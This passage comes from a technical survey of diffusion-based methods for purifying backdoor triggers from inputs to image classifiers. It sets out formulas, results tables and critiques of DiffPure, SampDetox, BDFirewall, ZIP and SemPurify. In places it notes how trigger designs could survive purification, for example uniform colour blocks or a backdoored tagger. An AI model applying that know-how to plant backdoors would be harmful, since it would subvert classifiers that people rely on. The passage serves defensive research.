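Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) proposed this method, called DiffPure, in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. They designed it to defend against the small perturbations in adversarial examples, not backdoors. DiffPure adds noise to the image by running the forward process part of the way, then removes it by running the reverse process back to the start. Under a standard set of attacks, it was more accurate than classifiers trained to resist such attacks, by up to 5.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.7 points on ImageNet.

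The amount of noise is the main design choice, and Nie and colleagues analyse it with two theorems. The first proves that clean and attacked pictures become harder to tell apart as noise accumulates. But the same is true of any two collections of pictures, including cats and dogs, so enough noise will also erase the correct label. The second theorem limits how far the purified picture x̂ can be from the clean picture x. With high probability,

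‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖ε‖ + C₁√(1/ā − 1) + ½C₂ ln(1/ā)

where ε is the attacker's perturbation and C₁ and C₂ do not depend on the amount of noise. The last two terms grow as noise increases, while the first stays at the full size of the perturbation. The bound is therefore lowest with no noise at all. It describes the damage that noise does to the picture, but it does not show that DiffPure removes the perturbation. Nie and colleagues conclude that the best noise level lies somewhere in between, and that it can be low because adversarial perturbations are small.

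### Why visible triggers are harder to hide

A backdoor trigger can change pixels much more than a typical adversarial perturbation does. Suppose a patch changes each pixel it covers by 1 on a scale from −1 to 1, half the distance from black to white. At ā = 0.9, that change shrinks to 0.95 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 3.0 for each pixel. Adversarial perturbations are commonly limited to 8/255 of the brightness range, or about 0.063 on the same scale, which gives a ratio of only 0.19. The noise hides the perturbation but leaves the patch plainly visible, and a denoiser meant to preserve visible content may well preserve the patch.

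This comparison is an intuition and not a proof, because a pattern spread over many pixels can still be recoverable when each pixel is mostly noise. Yang, Jia and colleagues, in *SampDetox* (2024), derive a formula that adds up the evidence over the whole picture. It gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily an observer could tell a noisy clean picture from its noisy triggered version:

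KL = ½ · ā/(1 − ā) · Σ(x_clean − x_triggered)²

A 3×3 patch covers nine pixels with three colour values each, so the sum is 27 and the divergence at ā = 0.9 is about 122. A perturbation of 8/255 in all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture has a sum of about 12 and a divergence of 54. The patch is still easier to detect, but its divergence is only about twice as large. In either case, an observer who knew the clean and triggered pictures exactly could tell them apart almost every time. A backdoored classifier does not have both pictures to compare, but it has been trained to recognise the trigger.

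Sun and colleagues, who proposed BDMAE, tested DiffPure on 500 CIFAR-10 images. DiffPure cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 99.0% to about 16% with either of two ways of running the reverse process, while BDMAE cut it to less than 1%. They say DiffPure was designed for imperceptible perturbations and has trouble removing triggers completely. DiffPure also lowered clean accuracy (CA), which they attribute to the reverse process changing the content of the images, especially at low resolution.

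Their set-up probably made the task harder. They used a public diffusion model for 256×256 pictures and enlarged the 32×32 CIFAR-10 pictures to fit. An enlarged picture is blurrier than most of the photographs the model was trained on, and a 3×3 trigger becomes a 24×24 block, with the same contrast over 64 times as many pixels. A diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 itself might have reduced both problems.

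Adding more noise everywhere would hide the object as well as the patch. ZIP (Shi et al.) and SemPurify (Yu et al.) blur the picture before regenerating it, while other methods vary the noise or purify only some of the pictures.

### DataElixir: purify repeatedly and watch the label

Zhou, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *DATAELIXIR*, use diffusion mainly to clean a poisoned training set. The defender trains a model on the suspect data, backdoor included, and uses it to examine each training picture:

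1. Add noise and denoise for several rounds, keeping the pictures from the last few steps of every round.
2. Let the backdoored model label all the kept pictures.
3. If every label matches the one in the dataset, treat the original picture as clean. If the labels agree with each other but differ from the one in the dataset, treat it as poisoned. If they are split, so that the second most common label passes a set count, treat it as suspicious.

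For example, suppose an attacker has put a trigger on a picture of a bird and labelled it "airplane". If purification removes the trigger in the first round, all the new labels are "bird". If removal takes several rounds, the labels start as "airplane" and switch to "bird". The label of a clean picture can also change when the noise damages the object, so there will be false alarms.

DataElixir uses the whole dataset to tell poisoned pictures from clean ones flagged by mistake. Poisoned pictures all start with the target label, but after purification their labels scatter over many classes. The method looks for a dataset label with unusually many flagged pictures and an unusually wide mix of new labels. If it finds one, it replaces only the flagged pictures that have that label. It replaces each with a purified version that differs substantially from the original, because a large difference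 suggests that the trigger is gone. A second model, trained on the data cleaned so far, helps relabel the suspicious pictures.

On CIFAR-10, DataElixir detected 37 to 57 percentage points more of the poisoned images than four other dataset-cleaning methods did. Models trained on its output had an attack success rate 11 to 85 points lower than models trained on the other methods' output.

Much of this is unavailable at test time. A user classifying one picture has no dataset label to compare with and no large collection in which a target label would stand out. The user can still purify the picture repeatedly and check whether the model's answer changes, but can't easily tell whether it changed because purification removed a trigger or because it damaged the object.

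### SampDetox: weak noise everywhere, strong noise where the picture changes

Another way to limit the damage is to use strong noise only where a trigger is likely. Sancdifi, an earlier diffusion-based method, finds these regions by covering the picture with random masks and measuring which parts most influence the suspect model. In tests by Yang and colleagues, with 2,000 masks per picture, it cut the ASR of a patch trigger on CIFAR-10 to 1.9%, but CA never exceeded 77.9% across ten attacks. On a clean picture, the most influential region is often the object itself, so the strong noise falls on the object.

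SampDetox finds the places without querying the model. It starts from a study in which Yang and colleagues applied ten attacks to 200 CIFAR-10 pictures each. They measured a trigger's visibility by how much it lowered the picture's structural similarity to the original, and its robustness by how much noise it took to change the target label. Triggers with low visibility always gave way to weak noise. The robust ones were all conspicuous, so a defender should be able to locate them. SampDetox has a stage for each kind:

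1. Add 20 steps of noise to the whole picture and denoise it. This should destroy the faint triggers.
2. Compare the result with the original, pixel by pixel, using structural similarity. A diffusion model that has never encountered the trigger should restore that region less faithfully than the rest.
3. Add noise again, up to 120 steps where the picture changed most and little where it hardly changed.
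4. Denoise each pixel for as many steps as it received.

They support the second step with a theorem that triggered regions change more than clean ones. However, the proof assumes that the diffusion model predicts noise less accurately on triggered pixels, which is nearly the same as the conclusion. This assumption would need to be tested for a bold patch under weak noise. By the standard formula for their noise schedule, 20 steps leave ā at about 0.998, so a patch with a contrast of 1 still has a signal-to-noise ratio of about 24. The diffusion model could reproduce such a patch almost unchanged. Even at 120 steps, ā is about 0.96 and the ratio is about 5, although the cleaner pixels around the patch may help the model replace it.

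The reported results on CIFAR-10 are good, with an ASR of at most 6.2% for nine of the ten attacks. CA stayed between 80.7% and 92.8%, at most 3.6 points below that of the undefended models. The exception was the striped SIG trigger, with an ASR of 11.0% and a poisoned accuracy (PA) of 65.1%. Denoising accounts for much of the accuracy, since CA was below 60% for every attack when the same noise was added without denoising.

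The step counts are a compromise between disabling the trigger and preserving the object. With weak noise only, ASR averaged over five faint triggers fell from 27.6% at five steps to 1.7% at 20. More noise brought no improvement, and CA fell from 90.7% at 20 steps to 82.3% at 40. For the five visible triggers, ASR was 30.1% after 40 steps of strong noise and 2.3% after 120. Increasing the count from 120 to 250 steps left ASR unchanged but lowered PA from 85.2% to 77.0%.

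Yang and colleagues also tested an attacker who adds noise during training so that the trigger will withstand noise. For a patch trigger, SampDetox still held ASR to about 2%. The same test with WaNet's warp is less informative, because the highest level of training noise prevented the backdoor from forming, and the attack succeeded only 1.4% of the time even without a defence.

### How the two methods did in a later comparison

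Yu and colleagues tested DataElixir and SampDetox as test-time purifiers, without giving either one clean images from the task. The table shows percentages averaged over five attacks.

| Pictures | No defence, CA | DataElixir, CA | ASR | PA | SampDetox, CA | ASR | PA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.4 | 88.6 | 1.3 | 68.9 | 78.1 | 0.9 | 74.5 |
| GTSRB | 98.1 | 94.8 | 13.6 | 34.3 | 51.9 | 5.3 | 47.0 |
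| Imagenette | 86.2 | 86.3 | 34.4 | 55.7 | 85.7 | 29.4 | 59.1 |

Yu and colleagues point out that DataElixir kept its high clean accuracy (CA) by leaving unflagged pictures unchanged. Its CA is therefore a poor measure of how much purification damages a picture. PA is a better measure because most triggered pictures are purified. With a patch trigger on traffic signs, CA was 94.4% and ASR only 2.5%, but PA was 41.7%, so the model still misread more than half of the triggered signs even though the trigger rarely worked.

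SampDetox had a CA of 51.9% on traffic signs here, compared with 92.6% or more in the original paper. The diffusion model is a likely reason, since Yang and colleagues used one trained for each dataset. In their own experiment with photographs of 100 celebrities and a patch trigger, CA was 92.1% when the diffusion model was trained on the same photographs and 90.3% when it was trained on others from the same collection. CA fell to 55.5% with a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, and fine-tuning that model on faces raised CA to 88.6%. ASR was below 2% in all four cases. The defender may not need clean images, but does need a diffusion model that has been trained on similar ones.

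On Imagenette, both methods failed almost completely against a noise pattern blended into the whole image. ASR was still 96.7% with DataElixir and 97.7% with SampDetox, although both had cut it to below 1% on CIFAR-10. Image size probably explains much of the difference. A 256×256 image has 64 times as many pixels as a 32×32 one, so the sum in the divergence formula is 64 times larger for a pattern of the same strength. Noise that hides the pattern in a small image can therefore leave it easy to recognise in a large one. With DataElixir, the label would then never change, so the image would pass through untouched. DataElixir's CA for this attack was 86.22%, compared with 86.19% undefended, which suggests that it altered very few clean images too.

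### BDFirewall: a different treatment for each kind of trigger

In BDFirewall, Li and colleagues object to how SampDetox measures visibility. SampDetox calculates structural similarity over the whole image, so it rates a small opaque patch as barely visible because most of the image is unchanged. This rating implies that weak noise will destroy the patch, even though the patch completely replaces the pixels it covers. Li and colleagues instead measure the change within the affected area and use the diffusion model only for triggers that are faint even there.

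Patches go to the local repair stage and faint overlays to a second network. To train the second network, they blend random patterns into clean pictures with a weight w between 0.1 and 0.4:

x_blend = (1 − w)x + w·t

The network learns to output the pattern t and to treat the clean picture as the "noise" around it. For a clean picture, it should output zero. BDFirewall then subtracts the output from the input. The formulas as written are slightly inconsistent, because subtracting the full pattern t would leave (1 − w)(x − t), which still contains a negative of the pattern. The subtraction removes the pattern only if the network outputs it at its blended strength, w·t, and the result is then a slightly darker or paler copy of the original.

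Only the third stage uses diffusion, and it adds 20 steps of noise, as does the first stage of SampDetox. Li and colleagues tested this stage alone, so their results can be compared with those of Yang and colleagues for weak noise alone. Both groups used CIFAR-10 and the same type of classifier. All figures are percentages.

| Attack | SampDetox, weak noise only, ASR | Full SampDetox, ASR | PA | BDFirewall, weak noise only, ASR | Full BDFirewall, ASR | PA |
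|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 6.6 | 2.1 | 90.2 | 95.0 | 2.4 | 84.7 |
| Input-aware | 3.8 | 1.5 | 88.6 | 93.2 | 3.5 | 82.8 |
| TrojanNN | 46.9 | 1.9 | 90.0 | 100 | 2.3 | 84.7 |
| Blended | 1.9 | 2.0 | 86.7 | 53.1 | 4.0 | 74.7 |
| SIG | 92.3 | 11.0 | 65.1 | 98.9 | 2.0 | 74.7 |
| BppAttack | 6.2 | 6.2 | 84.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 82.8 |
| WaNet | 5.6 | 5.6 | 88.9 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 84.4 |

The two groups agree that weak noise followed by denoising disables WaNet's warp and BppAttack's reduced colours but does almost nothing to SIG's stripes. They disagree completely about the BadNets patch. BDFirewall's result is easier to explain, because at a signal-to-noise ratio of about 24 the noise barely hides a patch. The backdoors that Yang and colleagues trained may have been unusually fragile. If so, the link between visibility and robustness that SampDetox relies on is weaker than their study suggests.

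The ablation also supports treating the triggers separately. Local repair alone cut the ASR of BadNets to 0.9% but left that of the blended trigger at 99.4%. Overlay removal alone cut the ASR of SIG to 14.9%, and adding the diffusion stage brought it down to 2.7%. The order of the stages also matters, since running the diffusion stage first raised the ASR of BadNets from 2.4% to between 25% and 28%.

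On 160×160-pixel Imagenette images, BDFirewall cut the ASR of a blended Hello Kitty trigger from 98.8% to 7.9%, with a PA of 67.3%. The other two methods had failed against a blended trigger on images of a similar size, although that trigger was a noise pattern and may have been harder to remove.

BDFirewall works best when its clean training pictures resemble those in the task, because its overlay network must learn what clean pictures look like in order to subtract everything else. When Li and colleagues trained its networks on CIFAR-100 instead of CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell by an average of 5.3 points, and the ASR of SIG rose from 2.0% to 8.4%.

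### Using fewer denoising steps

Every denoising step requires a full pass through the diffusion model, so researchers have tried to skip some. Denoising diffusion implicit models (DDIM) use the same trained network but skip many steps at a time. Yang and colleagues took every twentieth step, which reduced the weak stage of SampDetox to one step and the strong stage to six. PA changed by at most about 0.2 points across the ten attacks.

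Li and colleagues found a much larger drop in PA from using fewer denoising steps. With five DDIM steps instead of 20 ordinary ones, BDFirewall's PA fell from 84.7% to 81.8% for BadNets and from 74.7% to 55.1% for SIG. With one step, it fell to 44.2% for BadNets and 28.7% for SIG. For WaNet, one step gave a PA of 47.0%, hardly better than the 45.9% they measured without denoising.

The two groups may have used different amounts of noise, because the number of steps does not determine ā unless the noise schedules match. But a single step that barely improves on no denoising has probably left most of the noise in the image. That suggests a problem with this sampler or diffusion model, so the result is weak evidence against fast denoising in general.

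## The case for blurring first and regenerating the lost detail: ZIP and SemPurify

Shi and colleagues hide the trigger by blurring the picture instead of adding noise, then use a pretrained diffusion model to fill in the missing detail. They call the method Zero-shot Image Purification (ZIP) because the defender needs no clean or triggered examples. Blurring suits this purpose because the defender can calculate exactly which part of the picture blurring preserves. The diffusion model has to match that part and can redraw the rest.

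### Splitting a picture into a coarse part and a fine part

The blur in ZIP, written A, is average pooling, which divides the picture into small square blocks and replaces each block with a single pixel of its average colour. Its pseudo-inverse, A⁺, returns the picture to its original size by copying each average into every pixel of its block. The enlarged picture still lacks the lost detail, but blurring it again gives the same averages, so AA⁺A = A.

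To split a picture x, add A⁺Ax and subtract it again:

x = A⁺Ax + (x − A⁺Ax) = A⁺Ax + (I − A⁺A)x

Here I is the operation that leaves a picture unchanged. The coarse part, A⁺Ax, is the blocky blurred picture. The fine part, (I − A⁺A)x, holds the difference between each pixel and its block's average. Blurring the fine part gives zero:

A(I − A⁺A)x = Ax − AA⁺Ax = Ax − Ax = 0

Suppose each block is a pair of pixels, and one pair has brightness values (100, 120). Its average is 110, so the coarse part is (110, 110) and the fine part is (−10, 10).

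Wang, Yu and Zhang (2022), in *Zero-Shot Image Restoration Using Denoising Diffusion Null-Space Model*, used this split to restore damaged photographs. Their method, DDNM, takes the coarse part from the blurred picture y and the fine part from a picture x̄ that a diffusion model generates:

x̂ = A⁺y + (I − A⁺A)x̄

Blurring x̂ gives y for any x̄. In the example, every pair of the form (110 − d, 110 + d) averages 110, so the diffusion model only has to supply a realistic d.

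### Guiding the denoising

In ZIP, the picture may carry a trigger p, so the defender blurs x + p to get x_A = A(x + p). ZIP then starts from pure noise and repeats four steps, with ā, β_t, σ_t and z defined as for ordinary diffusion:

1. The diffusion model predicts the noise ê in the current picture x_t.
2. ZIP replaces the coarse part of x_t with that of the blurred input, at the current noise level: x̂_t = √ā A⁺x_A + (I − A⁺A)x_t + √(1 − ā) A⁺A ê
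3. ZIP mixes the guided picture with the unguided one: x̃_t = (1 − ā^λ) x̂_t + ā^λ x_t
4. ZIP removes part of the predicted noise and adds a little fresh noise: x_{t−1} = (x̃_t − β_t ê / √(1 − ā)) / √(1 − β_t) + σ_t z

An ideal guidance formula would also subtract √ā A⁺Ap, the coarse part of the trigger. The defender doesn't know p, so ZIP leaves this term out. Shi and colleagues argue that the term is small because ā is close to zero at the start, attackers prefer faint triggers, and blurring removes most of a finely patterned trigger. The second reason does not apply to an opaque patch.

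The value of ā rises towards 1 during denoising, and the omitted term grows with it. The mixing in step 3, called a confidence score in the paper, therefore weakens the guidance as the picture becomes clearer. The constant λ controls how late this happens. When ā reaches 0.9, the guided picture has a weight of 65% if λ is 10, but only 19% if λ is 2. There is no guidance if λ is zero, and the guidance stays at full strength if λ is infinite.

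To save time, ZIP uses the DDIM sampler, which estimates the finished picture at each step and jumps ahead:

x̃₀ = (x̃_t − √(1 − ā_t) ê) / √ā_t

x_s = √ā_s x̃₀ + √(1 − ā_s − σ_t²) ê + σ_t z

Here s is 50 steps closer to the finished picture than t, so about 20 jumps replace 1,000 ordinary steps. ZIP can also purify many small pictures at once by tiling them into a large one, such as 64 CIFAR-10 pictures in a 256×256 mosaic.

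### Which part of the trigger disappears

For full guidance, Shi and colleagues derive a corollary about the purified picture x̂₀:

x̂₀ = x + A⁺Ap + δ, with Aδ = 0

The output is the sum of the clean picture, the coarse part of the trigger, and an error δ that blurring would remove. Three triggers on the pair (100, 120) illustrate this.

| Trigger p | Triggered pair | Average after blurring | Coarse part of the trigger, A⁺Ap |
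|---|---|---|---|
| (8, −8) | (108, 112) | 110 | (0, 0) |
| (8, 0) | (108, 120) | 114 | (4, 4) |
| (8, 8) | (108, 128) | 118 | (8, 8) |

Averaging the two pixels cancels the trigger (8, −8) but leaves (8, 8) unchanged, because it is the same for both pixels. The diffusion model can add any fine detail to the pair with the (8, 8) trigger, but under full guidance the pair's average must stay at 118. Averaging turns a trigger of (8, 0) into (4, 4), which leaves both pixels slightly too bright.

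The corollary is weaker than it looks, because it puts no limit on the size of δ. Even the untouched triggered picture satisfies it, since x + p = x + A⁺Ap + (I − A⁺A)p and δ can be the last term, the fine part of the trigger. The theorem behind the corollary also allows the trigger to remain. It limits how far the result of each step can be from the clean picture *plus the blurred trigger*, so a small error does not mean that the trigger has gone.

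ZIP's design gives a better guarantee. Its diffusion model starts from pure noise and receives only the blurred input, so the trigger can affect the result only through Ap. If Ap is zero, as it is for (8, −8), the purified picture has exactly the same distribution as it would without the trigger. The guarantee therefore covers only the part of a trigger that blurring removes. Smooth patterns mostly survive, as they do with plain blurring, and an attacker who knows the block size could also build a trigger that survives by using blocks of uniform colour.

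The guarantee is weaker still on CIFAR-10, where Shi and colleagues guide the diffusion model with the average of the guidance from a blurred copy and a greyscale copy of the picture. The greyscale copy keeps every pixel's brightness, which presumably helps preserve detail in such small pictures. But it also keeps triggers such as a fine black-and-white checkerboard, which the blur would have removed. A trigger is therefore certain to vanish only if it disappears from both copies.

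### The original results

In 2023, Shi and colleagues tested ZIP against three attacks on a ResNet-34 classifier. BadNets and PhysicalBA used small patches as triggers, and the third attack blended its trigger over the whole picture at 20% opacity. The table compares ZIP with blurring alone, with all figures in percentages.

| Pictures and trigger | No defence, CA | Blur, CA | ASR | PA | ZIP, CA | ASR | PA |
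|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 82.31 | 58.19 | 21.78 | 53.47 | 78.97 | 5.53 | 79.10 |
| CIFAR-10, blended | 80.26 | 55.91 | 3.04 | 49.91 | 72.62 | 7.75 | 57.98 |
| CIFAR-10, PhysicalBA | 85.30 | 41.84 | 1.09 | 41.37 | 80.10 | 4.33 | 80.33 |
| GTSRB, BadNets | 96.53 | 95.98 | 7.33 | 95.11 | 96.18 | 6.19 | 96.03 |
| GTSRB, blended | 96.58 | 93.68 | 11.07 | 73.91 | 95.74 | 8.53 | 81.27 |
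| GTSRB, PhysicalBA | 96.83 | 91.00 | 5.53 | 90.53 | 95.44 | 6.57 | 94.91 |
| Imagenette, BadNets | 84.99 | 81.47 | 16.45 | 79.94 | 84.05 | 7.55 | 83.97 |
| Imagenette, blended | 86.14 | 78.95 | 79.41 | 25.57 | 81.42 | 8.35 | 78.36 |
| Imagenette, PhysicalBA | 90.67 | 84.84 | 32.40 | 74.87 | 87.26 | 10.91 | 86.54 |

On Imagenette, ZIP averaged a clean accuracy (CA) of 84.24%, an attack success rate (ASR) of 8.94% and a poisoned accuracy (PA) of 82.96%. Without a defence, CA averaged 87.27% and PA averaged 19.82%. Regenerating the detail helped most on CIFAR-10, where blurring alone made many pictures unrecognisable. On traffic signs with a patch, blurring alone did nearly as well as ZIP.

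ZIP's weak case is the blended trigger on CIFAR-10. It stopped most of the attacks, but PA was only 57.98%, almost 15 points below CA. Yu and colleagues later measured nearly the same PA, 58.14%, for this combination. Remnants of the trigger apparently still interfere with recognition. Some of the damage may come from lost contrast, because blending at 20% leaves the picture with 80% of its original contrast, and the blurred copy is just as faded.

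Some of the ASR figures make ZIP look worse than it was. For BadNets on traffic signs, ASR and PA add up to 102%, which is possible only if correctly labelled signs of the target class count towards both. That class makes up 5.70% of the test pictures, so most of the 6.19% ASR is probably correct answers. If Shi and colleagues counted the same way on Imagenette, most of the 8.94% ASR there is probably correct answers too.

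The choice of triggers, on the other hand, favoured ZIP, because all the patterns were random and averaging cancels much of a random pattern. If the blended pattern takes every brightness from 0 to 255 equally often, then at 20% opacity it changes pixel brightness with a standard deviation of about 15, and averaging over 4×4 blocks reduces this to less than 4. The same blur would hardly weaken a trigger such as a large cartoon or a broad stripe.

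### Why loosening the guidance matters

Shi and colleagues also compared ZIP with DDNM and with DiffPure, which adds noise and removes it without guidance. All figures are percentages for Imagenette.

| Method | BadNets, CA | ASR | PA | Blended, CA | ASR | PA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 78.85 | 91.41 | 18.11 | 80.63 | 43.82 | 56.68 |
| Blur, then DiffPure | 75.13 | 10.16 | 74.31 | 75.89 | 13.53 | 73.98 |
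| Blur, then DDNM | 84.56 | 9.14 | 82.24 | 85.37 | 93.37 | 15.46 |
| ZIP | 84.05 | 7.55 | 83.97 | 81.42 | 8.35 | 78.36 |

Blurring makes the main difference against the patch trigger. With DiffPure alone, 91.41% of attacks succeeded, but blurring the image first reduced that to 10.16%. DDNM and ZIP restored more of the object than DiffPure did because the blurred image guided them at every step.

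Against the blended trigger, DDNM kept more clean accuracy than ZIP but let 93.37% of attacks through. Blurring had reduced the trigger pattern to a few levels of brightness, but that was apparently still enough to activate the backdoor. Shi and colleagues explain that DDNM restores the trigger along with the picture.

Without the confidence score, ZIP's estimate of the finished picture is algebraically the same as DDNM's, although the two methods then take slightly different steps. The main difference is that ZIP relaxes the guidance towards the end. This lets the diffusion model smooth away leftover blocks of noise, which are unusual in photographs, but lowers CA by about four points. If this explanation is right, ZIP beat the blended trigger by departing from the blurred picture, so the corollary, which assumes full guidance, does not describe what happened.

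The choice of λ therefore matters, and the experiments don't quite match the zero-shot setting. Shi and colleagues set λ to 2 for the blended trigger and 10 for the patches, but a real defender doesn't know which kind of trigger to expect. They give no results for a single λ across all the attacks. Using 10 for everything might let many blended triggers through, and using 2 might reduce accuracy on clean pictures. On Imagenette, they also used smaller blur blocks for BadNets than for the other two attacks, although using 4×4 blocks throughout would have given almost the same averages.

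Other researchers have been more critical of ZIP. In BDFirewall, Li and colleagues argue that ZIP works only against small triggers and often damages clean features. The Imagenette results for the blended trigger contradict the first claim, at least for random noise, while the CIFAR-10 results support the second. *BadToken* (2025), which attacks models that describe pictures in words, reports that ZIP weakened the attack but often restored the trigger, especially when the trigger was a patch. One would expect the coarse part of a patch to return, because the blurred picture still contains its rough colour and position, which guide the diffusion model.

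ZIP also depends on a diffusion model suited to the input images. Shi and colleagues expect worse results on highly specialised images and suggest replacing the model or fine-tuning it on some examples. Fine-tuning would remove part of the zero-shot advantage.

### SemPurify: adding a description of the picture

A blurred picture can fit several different objects. A diffusion model that receives nothing else may restore a plausible animal of the wrong species, or change a small detail that the classifier needs. SemPurify, the method that Yu and colleagues propose, gives the restoring model a description of the content as well. It has three stages:

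1. The Recognize Anything Model (RAM), a public network that tags pictures, processes the incoming picture. Its encoder produces embeddings, which are lists of numbers that record visual features, and a second part turns these into tags such as "church", "clock" and "sky".
2. A linear transformation, such as blurring, disrupts any trigger in the picture.
3. A text-to-image model based on Stable Diffusion restores the transformed picture, using the tags and embeddings as guidance.

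The restoring model works on a compressed version of the picture, h. Each denoising step is

h_{t−1} = D(h_t, t, b, S_e, S_t) + σ_t z

where D is the denoising network, b is the blurred picture, S_e the embeddings and S_t the tags. The three kinds of guidance enter D by different routes. The blurred picture goes through ControlNet, an added network that steers the layout of the output. The tags go in as a text prompt. The embeddings go through extra attention layers, which let each part of the picture draw on the features relevant to it. When the last step is complete, a decoder turns h back into a full picture.

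Unlike full guidance in ZIP, SemPurify's design doesn't force the output to match the blurred picture exactly. Its network learned during training how closely to follow each kind of guidance, so SemPurify has no equivalent of ZIP's corollary, and the case for it rests on experiments.

Yu and colleagues reused a restoring model that Wu, Yang and colleagues (2023) built in *SeeSR* to turn poor-quality photographs into sharp ones, and did not train it on the pictures they tested. Wu and colleagues kept Stable Diffusion frozen and trained only the added parts. For each training picture, the network received a degraded copy along with its tags and embeddings, and learned to predict the noise added to the compressed version of the sharp original.

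Their work also shows that a wrong description can spoil a restoration. An earlier method distorted the ship in a blurry picture when given the tag "airplane", and drew a bird instead when given a mistaken caption. Wu and colleagues traced such mistakes to taggers that had received degraded pictures, so they retrained the tagger RAM to make its output for a degraded picture resemble its output for the sharp one.

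SemPurify avoids the problem more simply, by running RAM before the blur. The tags are then more accurate, but RAM receives the trigger too.

### Tags against embeddings

Yu and colleagues ran SemPurify on Imagenette with embeddings only, with tags only, and with both, to find out what each kind of description contributes. These are their results for four attacks, in percent. The "Cartoon" trigger is a faint picture of a blue elephant mixed over the whole image.

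| Trigger | CA, embeddings | CA, tags | CA, both | ASR, embeddings | ASR, tags | ASR, both | PA, embeddings | PA, tags | PA, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 83.21 | 68.84 | 83.18 | 1.07 | 0.16 | 0.99 | 83.36 | 69.22 | 83.18 |
| Blended noise | 84.02 | 70.92 | 84.38 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 81.98 | 70.77 | 82.64 |
| Cartoon | 73.42 | 56.78 | 79.36 | 6.96 | 0.31 | 6.11 | 72.58 | 60.22 | 77.65 |
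| WaNet | 82.39 | 65.75 | 76.94 | 1.80 | 0.39 | 1.55 | 82.70 | 65.37 | 76.91 |

The embeddings contribute more than the tags to preserving CA, which was 13 to 17 points lower with tags alone than with embeddings alone. A list such as "church, clock, sky" is enough to generate a church but not to reproduce the particular one in the input image. Tags alone also gave the lowest ASR, but a purifier that redraws so much of the image will usually remove the trigger too.

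Yu and colleagues conclude that tags and embeddings complement each other. The results for the cartoon support this, since adding tags to the embeddings raised PA by five points and CA by six. But adding tags changed both by less than a point for BadNets and the blended noise, and lowered both by more than five points for WaNet. The WaNet loss is uncertain because the paper's main results list a PA of 82.34% with both kinds of guidance, compared with 76.91% here. If the higher figure is correct, the tags made almost no difference to WaNet.

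The experiment also lacks a version with neither tags nor embeddings. SemPurify had a higher average PA than ZIP on all three datasets, but its generator is much larger and was trained for a different task. Stable Diffusion was trained on billions of captioned pictures and may restore a blurred dog well without a description that identifies it as a dog. The ablation shows that embeddings are far more useful than tags, but it doesn't show how much of SemPurify's advantage over ZIP comes from having a description of the picture.

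### Why the tagger must be trustworthy

In ZIP, a trigger that disappears completely under blurring cannot affect the output. SemPurify lacks this property because its tagger, RAM, processes the original picture and its tags guide the restoring model. SemPurify therefore depends on Yu and colleagues' assumption that the tagger has no backdoor. If an attacker had planted a backdoor in the tagger as well, the trigger could change the tags to "dog", and the restoring model might draw dog features into a picture of a church.

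A tagger without a backdoor seems to withstand the tested triggers. In one example, a patch made the classifier label a church as "dog". RAM gave the same tags as for the clean picture and added only "daylight" and "lead to", which are unrelated to dogs. This is reassuring about the tags, because a trigger for one network's backdoor has no special meaning for another network. The embeddings are harder to check because they record fine visual features and can't be read like a list of words. For the cartoon trigger, the ASR was 6.96% with embeddings alone and 0.31% with tags alone, possibly because the embeddings carried some of the cartoon into the restored picture.

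Even an accurate tag can help the attacker when the trigger is a real object. If the trigger is a pair of black sunglasses, the tag "sunglasses" prompts the restoring model to draw them back in.

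## How much clean accuracy and time does purification cost?

Most purifiers have a setting that controls how much they change the picture, such as the size of a blur or the number of noise steps. Stronger settings disable more triggers but also destroy more of the object in the picture. Shi and colleagues measured this trade-off for ZIP by blending a random pattern over 256×256 Imagenette pictures and trying three blur kernels, which average blocks 2, 4 or 8 pixels wide.

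| Blur kernel | CA | ASR | PA | CA minus PA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 86.14 | 99.85 | 10.19 | 75.95 |
| 2 | 84.05 | 26.11 | 63.46 | 20.59 |
| 4 | 81.42 | 8.35 | 78.36 | 3.06 |
| 8 | 71.03 | 7.69 | 67.13 | 3.90 |

Poisoned accuracy (PA) peaks at the middle strength because two kinds of error lower it. Purification damages some pictures so badly that the model can't recognise them, which lowers clean accuracy (CA) and PA by about the same amount. Other pictures still contain enough of the trigger to mislead the model, which pulls PA below CA. Moving from kernel 2 to kernel 4 lowers CA by less than three points and narrows the gap between CA and PA by more than 17 points. Moving to kernel 8 lowers CA by another ten points and doesn't narrow the gap further, because few working triggers remain.

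Beyond a certain kernel size, more blurring damages the picture further with little added benefit, and simple arithmetic shows why. After blurring, the random pattern still changes brightness with a standard deviation of about 7 on the 0–255 scale with kernel 2, 4 with kernel 4 and 2 with kernel 8. Kernel 8 removes only a little more of the pattern than kernel 4, but it reduces the picture to 32×32 averages, the pixel resolution of a CIFAR-10 photograph, so the diffusion model has to generate all the finer detail itself.

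The best blur strength depends on the trigger. The weakest blur worked best against a small patch, with a PA of 83.97% for kernel 2, 82.39% for kernel 4 and 72.50% for kernel 8. Kernel 4 looks like a sensible compromise for these two attacks, but a defender who has never encountered the trigger can't run this test to choose a kernel.

Purification can lower clean accuracy without giving much protection. When Shi and colleagues replaced the blur with a conversion to greyscale, clean accuracy on the model with the blended trigger fell to 79.79%, lower than with the kernel 4 blur, and 99.40% of attacks still succeeded.

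### Six purifiers on the same models

In 2026, Yu and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of purifiers that need no clean images from the task. They trained ResNet-34 classifiers with five backdoors: two patch attacks, blended noise, a blended cartoon and WaNet's warp. They applied their own method, SemPurify, and five others. Each cell gives CA / ASR / PA, in percent, averaged over the five attacks.

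| Method | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 89.4 / 99.9 / 10.1 | 98.1 / 99.8 / 5.9 | 86.2 / 89.9 / 18.8 |
| ShrinkPad | 65.3 / 21.9 / 43.5 | 51.4 / 8.5 / 44.7 | 77.8 / 20.3 / 58.5 |
| BDMAE | 88.3 / 40.3 / 45.9 | 97.3 / 26.2 / 65.7 | 80.7 / 35.7 / 44.8 |
| ZIP | 75.7 / 2.7 / 71.7 | 81.3 / 6.8 / 75.3 | 81.3 / 6.6 / 78.8 |
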